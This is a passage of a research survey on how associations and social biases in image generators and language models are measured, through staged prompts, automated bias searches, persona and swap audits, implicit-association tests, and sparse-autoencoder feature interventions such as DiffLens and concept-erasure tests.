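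The staged prompts give better evidence about the links themselves, because they change when each word can act. For "A polar bear in a desert", the model receives only "A desert" for the first two of 50 denoising steps, and then the full prompt. For a coin floating on water, it begins with a leaf and switches to the coin at the fourth step. A language model plans these substitutions, following a rough timetable from Huberman and colleagues:

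- Steps 0–2 fix the layout and the main areas of colour.
- Steps 3–6 fix the shape, size, pose and position of objects.
- Steps 7–10 fix what the objects are and what they are made of.
- Later steps add fine detail.

On this timetable, a link between an animal and its usual setting affects the image almost immediately. The snow is already there when the type of bear is being determined, and later steps can't remove it. The same rigidity is a problem when a change comes too late. In one example, the intended image was a mother duck guarding three rubber ducks. The substitute prompt asked for ducklings, and switching prompts late changed only the ducklings' fine details.

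The researchers gave the language model the timetable as a rule of thumb, but a further test supports it. On the difficult subset, moving the switches by one step in either direction left the score at 62.1. Moving them by up to two steps lowered it to 58.5, still well above the 44.3 for ordinary prompting. The exact step matters little as long as the prompt omits the conflicting word during the stage when it would cause errors.

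Huberman and colleagues attributed 63% of the remaining failures to an unsuitable substitute, 33% to the model's own limits, such as trouble drawing an empty swimming pool, and 3% to poor timing. In many of the cases with an unsuitable substitute, choosing a better one by hand solved the problem.

### Editing a picture for another country

Image editors, which change an existing picture according to an instruction, allow a different kind of matched test, in which the starting picture stays the same and only the requested country changes. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) ran this test for China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, after testing five image generators on the same countries. The generators had an American default, since their images for prompts that named no country were most similar to those for the United States.

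The editing prompts were instructions to transform a picture into, for example, "the Nigerian style". Two editors kept the layout and pose but often only changed colours or added national symbols, without changing clothes and buildings to suit the country. People often kept their original skin tone when the target was an African or Asian country. Edits towards the United States stayed photographic, while edits towards the other countries often produced drawings or paintings.

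*Exposing Blindspots* calls this "shortcut editing". The word "style" may be part of the cause, since a Chinese style of painting is a more familiar idea than an American one. Adding details about the period or context didn't noticeably help in preliminary trials, which suggests the shortcut is hard to override. However, these comparisons were made by eye, with no count of failed edits.

In another experiment, which did include ratings, five editors each made five successive changes to a picture, with the same instruction to represent a given subject and country. CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches its text, stayed flat or rose slightly, while ratings from people who knew the country fell sharply. Those ratings average image quality with cultural accuracy, so some of the fall may have come from repeated editing degrading the image. Even so, an audit that relied on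 CLIPScore would have missed the decline, perhaps because a flag is enough to make a picture match the name of a country.

### Searching without a list

Each of these studies began with an attribute that the researchers already suspected. Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, had a language model supply the suspicions. The method takes any prompt, such as "a philosopher", and has five steps:

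1. GPT-3.5 proposes *axes* along which the images might be biased, such as gender, culture or facial expression.
2. For each axis it writes *counterfactual prompts*, which add one particular value to the original, such as "a Native American philosopher".
3. The image model generates 48 images from the original prompt and from each counterfactual.
4. A vision-language model answers questions about every image, and the program counts the concepts in its answers.
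5. A Concept Association Score compares the counts for the original prompt with those for each counterfactual.

The score adds up the smaller of the two counts for every concept, then divides by the sum of the larger ones:

score = sum of smaller counts / sum of larger counts

Suppose the images for "a philosopher" contain 40 men, 8 women and 12 books. The images for "a male philosopher" contain 48 men and 12 books, and the images for "a female philosopher" contain 48 women and 12 books. The male version scores (40 + 0 + 12) / (48 + 8 + 12), or 0.76, and the female version scores (0 + 8 + 12) / (40 + 48 + 12), or 0.20, so the original images are much more like the male ones. The average distance of the two scores from their mean is 0.28. The method divides this by the largest possible value, 0.50, to get a single bias figure of 0.56 for the axis.

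For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the strongest axes for "a philosopher" were culture, gender and facial expression, and most of the philosophers it generated were Greek. Across prompts with several possible social biases, the bias scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.51.

The measure reports zero bias when the original images resemble all the counterfactuals equally. This happens if the original images are diverse, but also if the model ignores the words added to the prompt. A model that drew the same Greek philosophers for every requested culture would get equally high scores and appear unbiased. The method therefore detects defaults that users can change but may miss the most severe shortcuts. The existing images could be used for an override test, which would only require checking whether the "Native American" philosophers look Native American.

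*OpenBias* (2024) starts from a large set of captions instead of a single prompt. A language model proposes biases, each with a question and a fixed list of answers, and a vision-language model answers the questions about the generated images. A bias's severity is lowest when the answers are evenly spread and highest when they are all the same. The defaults it found in Stable Diffusion XL include yellow trains and Apple laptops, which few people would have thought to check. An even spread is an odd baseline for some of these, since real trains don't come in every colour equally often.

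*MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) uses no fixed questions and also automates the choice of prompts. A language model writes 15 variations on a prompt, and the program looks for variations that none of the image model's 15 images resemble. It keeps the prompts with the largest gaps between variations and images, has the language model alter them and repeats the search. The search found a case where FLUX.1 Schnell always drew a dog on grass. The same measure showed that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew nurses mostly in black and white. The models drew the missing variations when prompted for them, so the grass and the black-and-white style were defaults.

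The comparison with *OpenBias* shows that fixed questions can miss patterns in the images. For a caption about a person holding a hot dog, *OpenBias* used questions about the person's gender, age and activity, but the images showed no person. Cohen and colleagues instead found that the location hardly varied.

They also report that settings were the most common kind of bias in every model they tested. This may reflect the language model as much as the image models. If most of its variations on a prompt change the setting, most of the gaps will involve settings too.

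### False alarms and blind spots

Broad searches also produce false alarms. An auditor who tests 200 nonexistent links at the usual 5% threshold will report about ten of them as real. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several automated searches in which language models proposed patterns in the behaviour of text and image models. Often between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. Checking each candidate on new outputs, with a stricter standard of evidence when there were more candidates, brought the rate down to around the 10% target but also discarded 36% of the true discoveries on average. They designed a method that recovers some of these by adjusting the standard to the number of candidates actually tested.

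The main weakness of *TIBET* and *OpenBias* is that they find only what the proposing model suggests. No statistical correction can help with an attribute that was never proposed. Chinchure and colleagues measured part of this problem by showing people 100 prompts, each with ten possible axes, and asking which ones might cause a bias. People agreed with 90% of GPT's proposals, but GPT had proposed only 54% of the axes that people chose. It had proposed 87% of the ones they chose for social biases such as gender, so most of the omissions concerned things like objects and settings. The true coverage could be lower, because people could choose only from the ten axes shown. They also saw no images, so they were judging only what might go wrong.

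An alternative is to examine the images before proposing any biases, so that nobody has to guess them in advance. In *AutoDebias* (2025), a vision-language model names the biases it detects in a set of images, including details as specific as spiky hair. The method was 91.6% accurate on the paper's own benchmark, compared with 31.1% for *OpenBias*, which wasn't designed for such fine details. *AutoDebias* still can't report anything that the vision-language model doesn't detect or can't describe.

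Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, avoid proposals by searching the image model's activations with a sparse autoencoder. They give the highest rank to features that are rarely active and whose images differ most from the average, such as a doctor in a suit among many in white coats. A person then looks at those images and decides what they have in common. The method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial systems. It also finds only attributes that the model sometimes produces, so if a model drew camels only in deserts, there would be no rare images to find.

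## Associations in text generated by language models

Text is easier to audit than images in one respect, because the model can state the attribute in writing. An auditor who wants to know the gender of an invented engineer can ask for a profile with a gender field and read the answer without a detector. Text also takes little compute to generate, so an auditor can collect thousands of samples per prompt. But people use language models for much more than inventing characters, and an association that appears in a model's stories may be absent when the same model answers a question or compares two job applicants.

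### One typical worker for each job

In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2026), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues asked four models for profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. Every request was independent and left gender and race open, and every reply filled in seven fields, including gender, ethnicity and salary. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation, and DeepSeek V3.1 wrote 1,000. (The paper gives the total as over 1.5 million, though these numbers add up to about 1.27 million.)

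The models barely varied the gender of the people they invented for a given job. In the median occupation, the more common gender made up 100% of the profiles from DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% from GPT-4 and 89% from Gemini. The researchers also measured entropy, which is 0 if everyone in a job has the same gender and 1 for an even split. It averaged 0.66 in the real workforce and between 0.15 and 0.45 in the profiles.

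The dominant profile doesn't always match the real majority:

| Occupation | Real workforce | Generated profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Chef | 23% women | 59% to 100% women, depending on the model |
| Software developer | 20% women | 85% women (Gemini) |
| Engineer | 15% women | 78% women (Gemini) |
| Housekeeper | about 52% Hispanic | 99.9% Hispanic (Gemini) |

In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender in the model's outputs didn't match the actual majority in that occupation. In 20 of those 27, the outputs showed mostly women in a mostly male job. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that safety training overcorrected, but an audit of outputs can't confirm this.

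The prompt may contribute to the narrowing. If 60% of the people in a job are women, a model that always answers "woman" is giving the most likely answer, but 10,000 such answers would include no men. The audit used only one wording and default settings. A follow-up could compare "a typical engineer" with "a random engineer", as the researchers suggest. It could also ask for a male housekeeper, since the existing profiles show only the model's defaults.

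### Comparing text with the world

Labour statistics, though a convenient reference, don't always count people the way a model labels them. Averaged over all four models, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points below the official figure, and the share of Hispanic workers was 17 points above it. The official figures count someone who is both White and Hispanic in both groups, but fewer than 1% of the profiles had more than one label, so part of the apparent shortage of White workers comes from this difference in counting. The average shift for women is also uncertain. In a regression on the pooled data, women are 6 points below their real share in a typical occupation, but in separate regressions they are 7 to 11 points above it for three of the four models. The figures for single occupations are easier to trust than these averages.

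As with the newer image models, the training data isn't public, so even a perfect count of the workforce couldn't show whether these models copied the association between housekeepers and Hispanic people from that data or amplified a weaker one. Comparing the output with the real world is still right for a company that uses invented customers to plan a product, because it shows how misleading those customers would be.

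The choice of reference can even reverse the verdict. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, had eight models write scripts and other media about people in 22 jobs and household roles. Men made up about 66% of the main characters. That was too many by the standard of a survey of 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, whose answers implied a smaller share of men in 19 of the 22 roles. But studies of film and television put the share of men at about 75%, so by that standard the scripts had too few. (Those studies didn't cover the same 22 roles, so the comparison is rough.)

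World statistics also have gaps. In India, the survey's correlation with official figures was 0.89 for formal jobs such as doctor and secretary, but only 0.42 across all 12 occupations. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the difference to labour surveys that miss many women in informal work.

### Generating, swapping and asking

The persona audit is an example of *open generation*, in which the prompt names a concept and the model supplies the attribute. In a *swap test*, the auditor supplies the attribute and changes nothing else, for instance by sending the same job application under two names. The auditor can also ask the model directly what it would state about a group. Open generation estimates a rate such as P(woman | nurse), while a swap test estimates a difference:

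P(hire | application, name A) − P(hire | application, name B)

A model could write every nurse as a woman and still recommend male and female nurses equally often. Similarly, three of the four models in the persona audit strongly associated gender with occupation, yet their median pay gap between men and women in the same job was zero, compared with $7,592 a year in the real workforce.

Swap tests isolate the effect of a name well, but each covers only one task. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no measurable disparity in the open-weight models it tested, but it limits this finding to pain management because the same model families show name bias on other tasks.

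A model's answers to direct questions can differ from what it writes in open generation. When Kazemi and colleagues asked their models who usually performs each role, the answers corresponded to 44% men, compared with 66% in the scripts. For cooks, the figures were 16% and 79%. The percentages for direct questions depend on an assumed conversion from a five-point scale. Outside the United States, the gap was small when the prompts were in English, but four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba. Van der Linden and colleagues found the opposite skew for cooks, with more women than in the workforce. They studied different models and countries, but the format of the request may also be part of the reason.

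Developers train models to reject stereotypes, which makes direct questions easy to pass. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 questions about two people that the text didn't contain enough information to answer. It correctly declined to choose on 98% of them. They then gave it a list of words and two names, such as Ben and Julia, and told it to write one of the names after each word. The score is:

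share of office words given to Ben + share of wedding words given to Julia − 1

It is 1 if every word follows the stereotype, 0 if there is no lean and −1 if every word goes against it. If Ben gets six of the seven office words and Julia three of the seven wedding words, the score is 6/7 + 3/7 − 1, or 0.29. (This follows the paper's worked example. Its printed formula divides by the number of words each name received, which would give 0.35.)

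The eight models leaned significantly to one side on 19 of 21 topics, mostly toward the stereotype. In one reply, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". The task has no option for "neither", so a slight preference can determine the answer for every word. The word "implicit", which researchers often use for such results, also may not be appropriate. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) argues that "indirect" would be more accurate, because the test shows how researchers obtained an answer, not whether the process behind it was automatic.

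Bai and colleagues also had the models invent a couple, Ben and Julia, and decide who should lead a workshop on management and who should lead one on weddings. Most models tended to give management to Ben. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4 about a single female student, it agreed 91% of the time that she should study science. Asking a model to compare two people can reveal a preference that separate questions may miss. A one-point rise in GPT-4's word score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7. However, the researchers put both tasks in the same prompt, so the model may only have been staying consistent with the list it had just written.

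In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on models from 2024 and 2025, with and without written reasoning before the answer. The table shows scores averaged over 15 stereotypes, with 50 runs for each.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
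| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is stronger evidence than the GPT one because the GPT one compares two different models. Reasoning made no significant difference in a control test with words such as "restore" and "cause", which are neutral in themselves but usually appear near pleasant or unpleasant words, so reasoning doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values that the models' training emphasised, which would explain why only the social stereotypes weakened.

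Newer models still produce stereotypes in open generation. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, collected about 650,000 stories in ten languages from 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character and a situation, such as a job interview. The researchers recorded an association between traits a and b when it was statistically significant and b was at least twice as common as usual:

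P(b | a) / P(b) ≥ 2

All 23 models linked non-binary characters with creative work, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. A panel of 247 people in the UK judged between 20 and 45 of each model's associations to be harmful. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 99.7% on the benchmark of questions about two people, on which GPT-4 also did well. The models' own judgments of the associations were only partly useful because they underrated the harm of stereotypes about education and income, which were among the most common harmful ones in the models' stories.

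That benchmark also becomes harder when the text hints at a group instead of naming it. In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 97% to 76% with hints, and GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped further. But their bias scores hardly changed, so the extra guesses weren't strongly stereotyped.

### Sentence patterns in place of meaning

Language models can form associations with sentence structure as well as with groups of people. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied links between subject areas and *syntactic templates*, which are sequences of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and another verb. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is meaningless but has the same template, and a model they tested still answered "France".

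To plant such links, they took facts from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact, such as facts about countries or artistic genres, its own sentence template. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on this data. Then they changed the words of the prompts, and also tried each fact in a template from another subject. The table shows how often the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, gave the original answer.

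| Change to the words | Subject's own pattern | Borrowed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

Borrowing a pattern lowered the largest model's performance by 54 percentage points, with the words otherwise unchanged. The drop was 51 points for the smallest model and 41 for the middle one, so greater size did not prevent it. Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same, which is good evidence that form mattered more than meaning. Random words usually did break the link, so the Paris example is an extreme case.

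The wording of the training sentences weakens the result somewhat. Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept it vague, with phrases like "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so that no word would reveal the subject. As a result, the sentence pattern was often the only clue to which fact the model was supposed to give. A model asked what a novelist is "associated with" could reasonably name a birthplace, an occupation or a language. The experiment shows that models can learn to rely on sentence patterns, but not how readily they do so when the words are informative.

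The test on existing models used ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a tweet is positive. For each item, the researchers treated the prompt templates with which a model answered correctly as familiar and the others as unfamiliar, then replaced words in both with synonyms. After the replacement, accuracy on the tweets was 85% with familiar templates and 48% with unfamiliar ones for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and 69% and 36% for GPT-4o. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both.

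This method of sorting exaggerates the gap. If some templates are clearer than others, a model will do better on them both before and after synonyms are swapped in, even if it has learned no link between grammar and subject. Shaib and colleagues also call their GPT-4o and Llama results speculative, because only OLMo 2 is known to have trained on these tasks. The experiments with planted links are therefore much stronger evidence than the tests on existing models. Links between grammar and subject could also matter for safety, since the form of a request can affect whether a model refuses it.

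### The cost of finding rare associations

Sampling works well for finding common associations but poorly for rare ones. If an association appears once in 1,000 outputs, an auditor needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (0.999^3,000 is about 5%). Showing that it is more common with one name than another takes far more samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one in 1,000 and two in 1,000 at the usual 5% significance threshold, the auditor needs about 23,500 outputs for each name.

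Even a large audit can have too few samples of each trait to find rare associations. *StereoTales* has 650,000 stories, but they are spread over 23 models, ten languages and 79 traits, which leaves about 360 stories for each trait and model across all languages. An association that occurs in one of every 1,000 such stories has only a 30% chance of appearing among those 360. The persona audit covered fewer concepts but has 10,000 profiles per occupation, which would contain such an association about ten times.

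Choosing queries carefully can reduce the cost if the auditor already knows what to measure. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed a method for systems that score existing texts, such as a detector of toxic comments. It estimates how much better the system separates toxic from harmless comments for one group than for another:

1. Send the system a small, balanced sample of comments and record its scores.
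2. Train two small models that both reproduce those scores approximately. Push one to make the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible.
3. Find the comments on which the two models disagree most, and send those to the system.
4. Retrain both models with the new scores, and repeat until their estimates of the gap are close together.

The method needs fewer queries because it skips comments on which both models already agree, since those would reveal little about the gap. On a toxicity detector with a planted gap of 0.14, it needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary balanced sampling. In a second test, where GPT-4.1-mini inferred people's professions from biographies, the method needed 340 queries and balanced sampling needed 1,748. The real gap there was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error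 of 0.02 could be as large as the gap.

The method needs a collection of texts with known answers and group labels, so it can't search for an association that nobody has suspected. It also doesn't help with rare traits in stories, because the stories don't exist until the model writes them. If an attribute depends on a single word, an auditor with access to the model's next-token probabilities doesn't need to sample, since one run can show that "she" has a probability of 0.001 after a given sentence. This doesn't work for a trait that emerges over several paragraphs, because no single next-token probability corresponds to it.

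## Features inside image generators

An auditor who has a model's weights can perform an *internal-feature audit*, recording the network's activations as it generates a picture and looking for the parts that correspond to a concept or attribute. Often the auditor then changes those parts to see how the picture responds. Such an audit may explain why a model draws sand behind its camels, which cannot be learned from the pictures alone.

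### From neurons to features

A neuron is one of the numbers in a layer's activations, and it rarely has a single meaning. The same neuron may have a high value for fur, snow and lace. One explanation is that a network represents more things than it has neurons, so each one corresponds to a combination of neurons, and each neuron belongs to many combinations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover those combinations, which researchers call *features*. It works in three steps:

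1. Encoding multiplies the activations by a table of learned numbers, which gives every feature a score. There are usually several times as many features as neurons.
2. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. Decoding multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, a list of numbers as long as the activations, and adds up the results to rebuild the original.

With h for the activations, s for the scores and b for a learned offset:

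s = TopK(W_enc × (h − b))

rebuilt h = W_dec × s + b

Training adjusts the two tables, W_enc and W_dec, until the rebuilt activations are as close as possible to the real ones.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0) for fur, (0.6, 0.8) for snow and (0, 1) for beards. The offset is zero and k is 1. The first neuron responds to fur and snow and the second to snow and beards, so neither alone shows which feature is present. If the activations are (3.4, 3.7), fur scores 3.4, beards score 3.7, and snow scores 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 3.7 = 5.0. TopK keeps only snow because it has the highest score. Decoding gives 5.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which approximates the original activations.

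To strengthen the snow feature by half, a researcher raises its score from 5.0 to 7.5 and adds the difference, 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8), to the original activations, which become (4.9, 5.7). The part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct doesn't change.

Real features have no labels. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so someone has to work out what each feature means by looking at the images in which it is active or by using a classifier. A feature may also have more than one meaning.

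### Correlation, readout and causal effect

A claim that a model "has a gender feature" can mean that a feature *correlates* with gender, so that it is more active on average in pictures of women than of men. It can also mean that the gender of the person in a single picture can be *read out* from the model's activations. Readout is the stronger claim. A feature that is active in 60% of the pictures of women and 50% of those of men correlates with gender, but guessing from it would be right only 55% of the time.

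Both claims can be true even if the rest of the network doesn't use the feature. To show that it does, researchers have to show a *causal effect*, meaning that changing the feature changes the picture. Internal binding requires the same kind of test.

Steering a feature may have a real effect that isn't limited to one concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) found that most features in its experiments were sensitive to only one concept, but steering one of them often affected many concepts.

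*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for distinguishing readout from causal effect. It takes four autoencoders for versions of Stable Diffusion and uses each in two ways to remove objects, such as horses, from pictures. The usual method pushes the object's features to negative values. The alternative uses the features only to locate the object, then overwrites the activations at those positions with activations from elsewhere in the same picture.

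| Autoencoder | Object removed, features changed | Object removed, patches replaced | Visible artifacts, features changed | Visible artifacts, patches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87% | 85% | 57% | 16% |
| SAEmnesia | 95% | 91% | 50% | 16% |
| G-SAE | 78% | 94% | 43% | 23% |
| SAE for SDXL Turbo | 14% | 14% | 61% | 8% |

Without any intervention, 1% to 2% of pictures had artifacts such as grey blobs. Depending on the autoencoder, changing the features pushed 19% to 84% of the activation values outside their normal distribution, and the network had never learned to handle such values. This made the features bad at removing a horse cleanly, even though they were good at finding one.

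In an audit, a ruined picture can look like a successful intervention. If a classifier no longer detects a horse, the horse is counted as removed, even if a grey smear has replaced it. Cassano and colleagues used a vision-language model to count artifacts, but it undercounted them. On a subset that 18 people also judged, the people found artifacts in 91% of SAEmnesia's pictures, while the model found them in 40%.

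The readout was also incomplete, because information about the object had evidently spread to patches where its SAeUron features were inactive. When the researchers replaced only the patches where those features were active, they removed the object 49% of the time. Replacing the neighbouring patches as well raised this to 85%.

### DiffLens, step by step

*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies these tools to social bias with a method called DiffLens. The method works on the U-Net, the denoising network in older diffusion models, which compresses the half-formed image to a small grid at the network's narrowest point, the *bottleneck*, and then expands it again. The paper tests P2, a model that generates faces without a prompt, and Stable Diffusion.

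1. **Autoencoder.** They trained an SAE on bottleneck activations from 35,000 generated faces for P2 and 100,000 for Stable Diffusion. It has 4,096 features for P2 and 5,120 for Stable Diffusion, and keeps 32 active at a time.
2. **Classifier.** They trained a simple linear classifier to read gender, age or race from the activations, using 1,000 generated pictures for each class.
3. **Attribution.** For each picture, they moved all the features gradually from a baseline, such as zero, to their actual values. Along the way they measured how strongly the classifier's answer responded to each feature.
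4. **Selection.** They added up these contributions over 1,000 pictures and kept the 30 features with the highest totals.
5. **Intervention.** During generation, they multiplied the selected features by a constant or added a constant to them, and passed only the difference back to the network, as in the snow example.

The third step uses a technique called integrated gradients. If F is the probability the classifier gives to, say, "woman", the contribution of feature i is:

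contribution = (actual value − baseline) × average slope of F with respect to feature i along the path

If a feature rises from 0 to 5 and the slope averages 0.06, the feature accounts for 0.30 of the change in probability. This step ranks features by how much they contribute to F, which is the classifier's output and not the finished image. Only the fifth step gives evidence of a causal effect.

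To balance the output, Shi, Li and colleagues picked a class at random for each batch and amplified its features. They multiplied gender features by 1.4 to 1.5, but features for "old" by 3 and features for "Black" by 5. Their score measures how far the mix of people in the pictures is from an even mix. For two genders, that distance is √2 × |share of women − 0.5|. P2's original score of 0.226 corresponds to a split of about 66 to 34, and Stable Diffusion's 0.564, an average over four occupations, to about 90 to 10.

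| Method | P2 gender | P2 age | P2 race | Stable Diffusion gender | Stable Diffusion age | Stable Diffusion race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.226 | 0.592 | 0.718 | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Most active neurons | 0.190 | 0.544 | 0.700 | – | – | – |
| Latent Editing | 0.003 | 0.606 | 0.317 | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 |
| H-Distribution | 0.048 | 0.511 | 0.494 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
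| Latent Direction | – | – | – | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
| Fine-tuning | – | – | – | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| DiffLens | 0.002 | 0.401 | 0.447 | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |

DiffLens did best on gender and age in both models, but other methods beat it on race. Its advantage was sometimes tiny. In P2, Latent Editing, which adds a single learned vector to the bottleneck, balanced gender almost as well (0.003) and had better image quality on the standard measure, although some of its faces looked distorted. Latent Editing barely worked on Stable Diffusion. The Stable Diffusion test covered only doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists, with 500 pictures for each.

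Another experiment separated the contributions of the autoencoder and the attribution step. When the researchers chose the most active SAE features instead of those with the highest attribution, gender in P2 became less balanced than before, with a score of 0.303, so being highly active evidently doesn't make a feature influential. Applying the attribution step directly to neurons lowered the score to 0.072 but made the pictures noticeably worse. Both the autoencoder and the attribution step therefore seem necessary.

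### What "gender" turned out to contain

Shi, Li and colleagues inspected the selected features by hand and found that several of the gender features represented something narrower, such as short hair, a moustache or a head turned to the side. The turned head also counted as an age feature, because it often appeared in pictures of older men. In the examples they show, they could change either short hair or pose without changing gender.

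Counting men and women can't produce this kind of finding, which also complicates the balanced results. If generating more men means amplifying short hair and moustaches, the extra men may be more stereotyped than the ones the model drew before, and the score would not reflect this.

The DiffLens experiments also don't test whether the model links an occupation to a gender. To test that, a researcher would turn up the activations for "firefighter" and count the men in the generated images. DiffLens turns up the activations for gender instead, which shows that the model has something like a control for gender, but not what normally activates it. Balancing the genders of generated firefighters could therefore leave the original link in place. *BiasMap* (2025) makes a similar objection to balancing outputs and looks for entanglement between demographic groups and other concepts in cross-attention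 maps, which show overlap but not causation.

### The same approach on several models

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, worked on the text encoder, which runs before any image exists. An earlier comparison of stages in Stable Diffusion had found a slight masculine lean there. Wu and Wang's team ran 257,478 short biographies of people in 28 professions through the encoder and trained an SAE on the activations. For each profession, they subtracted the average feature scores for women from the average for men to get a gender direction. During generation, they subtract a little of that direction from the activations for the job word. For a profession outside the 28, they use a blend of the directions for similar professions.

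The method is described as model-agnostic because it works with any generator that uses this family of text encoder, but a new autoencoder was trained for each of the four versions of Stable Diffusion tested. Features found in one version therefore don't carry over to another.

The steering had a small effect. The test used ten pictures for each of 83 professions, generated from prompts that left gender open, and measured the average share of the more common gender. With ten pictures per profession, a perfectly balanced model would score about 62%. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share fell from 85.18% to 83.49%, a difference of 14 pictures out of 830. Chance could easily produce that difference unless the pictures with and without steering used the same seeds. In Stable Diffusion XL, the share fell by more than six points, but the Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, dropped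 from 13.79 to 10.25. Perhaps most of the skew arises after the text encoder, or perhaps the steering was too weak.

Their figures for the unmodified models are more informative because they are an override test. Given prompts such as "a photo of a woman who works as a plumber", Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the wrong gender in only 14 of 1,660 pictures (0.84%), and Stable Diffusion XL never did. So a model can have an 85% default and still almost always follow a direct request, which agrees with the earlier result for captions that mentioned gender. The 14 errors could be concentrated in one or two professions, though. After steering, Stable Diffusion XL made some of these errors, so the intervention damaged an ability the model already had.

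### Concepts that stop appearing

Developers sometimes edit a model to stop it from drawing something, such as a copyrighted character, and usually check the edit by prompting for that thing. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a concept is gone from a model that no longer draws it when prompted. They used six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to target each of 13 concepts, including cats, painters' styles, film characters and nudity. In 67 of the 78 combinations, there were enough test cases in which the original model drew the concept and the edited one didn't. The researchers then adjusted the edited model's activations along SAE features associated with the concept, without changing its weights or the prompts.

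In 40 of the 67 combinations, a detector found the concept again at least 20 percentage points more often than when the researchers changed random features by a similar amount. These 40 included 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving styles or copyrighted content.

The count of 40 is generous because it includes any combination that passed under either of two settings, which separately produced 22 and 37, and because the researchers had already seen some of the test results when they made their choices. In a fresh test on cats with everything fixed in advance, the detector fired on 7 of 48 pictures, against none for random features, which falls short of the 20-point margin. The detector also accepted fragments, such as cat fur without a cat. People judged 10 of 20 sampled cat pictures to show a recognisable cat in the requested scene, compared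 with 1 of 20 for random features. A trial on the newer FLUX.1-schnell gave 11 of 48 against 8 of 48, a difference too small to mean much.

The experiment can't establish whether the concept was still inside the edited model. The changes used values from the original model, which carried information about the concept and could make it appear even when the prompt didn't mention it. The edited model may have produced a cat from what it retained of the concept or from the values the researchers supplied. Shi, Wei and colleagues leave open how much of the concept remains. Their result does show that when a concept is missing from ordinary outputs, this is weak evidence that it is missing from the model, as Park and colleagues' experiment with women in hats had already suggested.

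### Confirming more than discovering

In all of these studies, the researchers decided what to look for before they examined the model. DiffLens needs a classifier for each attribute and had three. Even the autoencoder for Stable Diffusion learned from prompts that specified a gender, an age or a race. SAE Debias, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, depends on biographies with gender labels, and the erasure audit began with a list of 13 concepts. These methods can confirm that a suspected attribute has features inside the model and show what those features do. They are much less likely to reveal that a model links camels with sand if nobody has trained a classifier for sand. In P2, DiffLens selects 30 of 4,096 features for an attribute and never examines most of the rest.

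The finer features are a partial exception, since nobody asked for moustaches. But they surfaced only because they helped a classifier recognise gender.

Some attributes are hard to name. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the examples of "a peaceful scenery" and bags, for which it isn't clear what a bias would be. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, who study language models, write that relying on labels skews a search toward features that are easy to annotate. Most of this research on image models has looked for gender, which is easy to annotate.

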